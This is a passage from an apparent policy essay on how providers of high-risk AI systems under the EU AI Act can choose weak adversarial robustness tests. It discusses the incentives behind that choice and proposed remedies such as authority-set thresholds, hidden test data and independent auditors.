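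Some tools produce compliance documents. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs attacks and links the results to seven sets of rules and guidance, including Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves clerical work, but the tool's developers chose the links themselves, so its output does not show that an authority would accept the evidence. *Auto-ART* also gives August 2026 as the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has since postponed.

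### The incentive to choose an easy test

A stronger attack can only lower the measured score, and the provider pays for the extra computation. Failure can also be expensive, because breaches of provider duties under the AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. A provider that chooses its own test therefore has a reason to stop before trying stronger attacks, even if it reports every number truthfully.

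The choice of attack can change the reported result much more than the choice of images. If the X-ray company drew ten random samples of 1,000 scans and reported only the best result, it would raise its score by about 2.2 points on average. If the model still labeled 850 scans correctly under Square Attack alone, reporting only that attack would raise the score by 15 points. Croce and Hein found differences of this size when they re-tested published models, though their results don't show that anyone chose a weak attack on purpose.

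Checklists offer limited protection against weak tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check on whether the provider carries out adversarial testing, but a provider could pass it using a weak attack. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) also includes a question about what numerical threshold counts as appropriate robustness. The provider must then commit to a number, but can still choose one that is easy to meet.

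Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the threshold and the perturbations before the test. Scionis and colleagues propose reporting a full robustness curve and the amount of computation used, which makes it harder to pick one favourable budget or conceal that the search for an attack was short. Hidden test data would stop providers from tuning a model to the test images or reporting only the best sample, but it would not make a weak attack stronger. NIST has announced a voluntary programme that uses hidden test data, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, whose first three tasks concern image analysis.

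A credible claim requires testers who want to find failures. Bisconti and Galisai recommend adversarial testing by teams independent of the developers. Owotogbe and colleagues propose that the audit disclose who selected and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor helped build the system. Disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, since an auditor who depends on the provider for future work still has a reason not to search too hard. A regulator could instead choose the auditor, or give outside researchers access to the packaged test environment after the provider has filed its claim.
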